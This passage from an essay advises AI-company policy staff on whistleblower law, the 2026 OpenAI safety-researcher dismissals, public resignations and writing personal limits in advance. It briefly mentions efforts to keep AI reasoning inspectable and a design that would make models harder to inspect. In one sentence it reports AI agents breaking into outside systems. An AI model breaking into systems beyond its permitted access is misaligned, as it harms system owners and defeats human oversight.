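EU law gives more protection to people who go public. The 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. It would help a policy employee in Brussels who knew that the company had given a regulator false information, but not one who disliked what the company told a member of the European Parliament about a future law.

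Securities law may fill part of the gap. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and this protection has covered Anthropic's staff since November 2026. If a company hid the same danger from investors and legislators, a policy employee could report the deception of investors. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal law. AIWI knows of no public outcome.

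### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed over an alleged leak, had taken none of these protected routes. They were talking to outside safety organisations, which they say was part of their work. In their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its rules as it went along.

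Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He says the company told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive message in an executive's inbox, which she could still access, and told the executive within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press report about a design that would make OpenAI's models harder to inspect.

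OpenAI says each of the three researchers broke clear rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with their recommendations. It had fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024, so it has enforced secrecy against safety staff before.

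Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", but the law probably doesn't protect the fired staff as whistleblowers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who explained that California protects reports to government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. He thought it probably shouldn't protect reports to outside safety groups, though he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. There is a good case for his view, since a company can't work with evaluators if every employee decides alone what to send them. But it leaves staff exposed when a company invites evaluators in without specifying exactly what staff may tell them.

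Policy staff are exposed in the same way because they regularly share drafts with trade associations, explain test results to officials and ask nonprofits for advice, usually with only an informal understanding that they may do so. After a dispute, a company could review those conversations and find a breach. A policy employee who works closely with outsiders should therefore get permission in writing, which the three researchers now urge OpenAI to provide for everyone.

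They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. This has not happened, since the company announced an agreement in November to embed METR and three other evaluators. It is harder to know whether staff now talk to those evaluators less freely.

### Resigning in public

An employee who resigns publicly loses their salary, any unvested equity and access to whatever the company learns next. They also can no longer threaten to leave. They can speak without a manager's approval, though duties of confidentiality continue.

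Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how large the effect of a public departure can seem. His warning went viral, and Dario Amodei then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to do so. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives had signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump by the end of the month. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, so the results were promises rather than federal law.

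It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The Hugging Face attack, which contributed to his resignation, had separately alarmed executives and legislators, and new reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems appeared that month. He probably drew attention to a danger that people were already prepared to believe in. OpenAI's policy researchers did not have that advantage when they left in 2024.

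A policy employee should therefore consider timing as well as principle. If they resign over a named amendment before the vote, legislators can still change it, whereas a resignation a month afterwards mostly comes too late. Waiting may achieve little, however. David Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight, but doubted that its rushed staff could have made big changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

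### Writing down one's limits beforehand

An employee can make these decisions more honestly by writing down, before starting the job, what she will refuse to do. Later she will have colleagues she likes, shares she may lose and a plausible reason to save her objection for the next dispute. Requests also tend to get worse gradually, so each looks only slightly different from one she has already accepted.

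A useful limit names an event and a response. A policy employee might write:

- If the company won't show me its legal analysis of an amendment, I will not tell an official that the amendment is harmless.
- If our lobbyists oppose in private a rule that I have praised in public for the company, I will ask in writing for a correction and stop speaking on the subject until I get one.
- If the company misleads a regulator about a dangerous test result, I will take legal advice and report it.
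- If executives order me to deceive an official, I will refuse, and resign if they insist.

"I will leave if the company stops being responsible" is much less useful, because she can always decide that it hasn't quite happened yet.

An employee's written limits can be wrong. For example, she may learn that an amendment she had committed to opposing fixes a real defect. Carlsmith had this kind of reason for not binding his future opinions. To allow for such changes, she can give a copy of her limits to a friend outside the industry and agree to explain any change to that friend before acting on it. If the explanation convinces only her colleagues, her workplace may have swayed her judgment.

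She can also show the company some of the limits before accepting the job, when she has the most bargaining power because the company wants her and she has no shares to lose. She could ask for the right to decline to vouch for particular proposals, which an honest employer would lose little by granting. An employer that refuses then is unlikely to agree during a fight over a bill.
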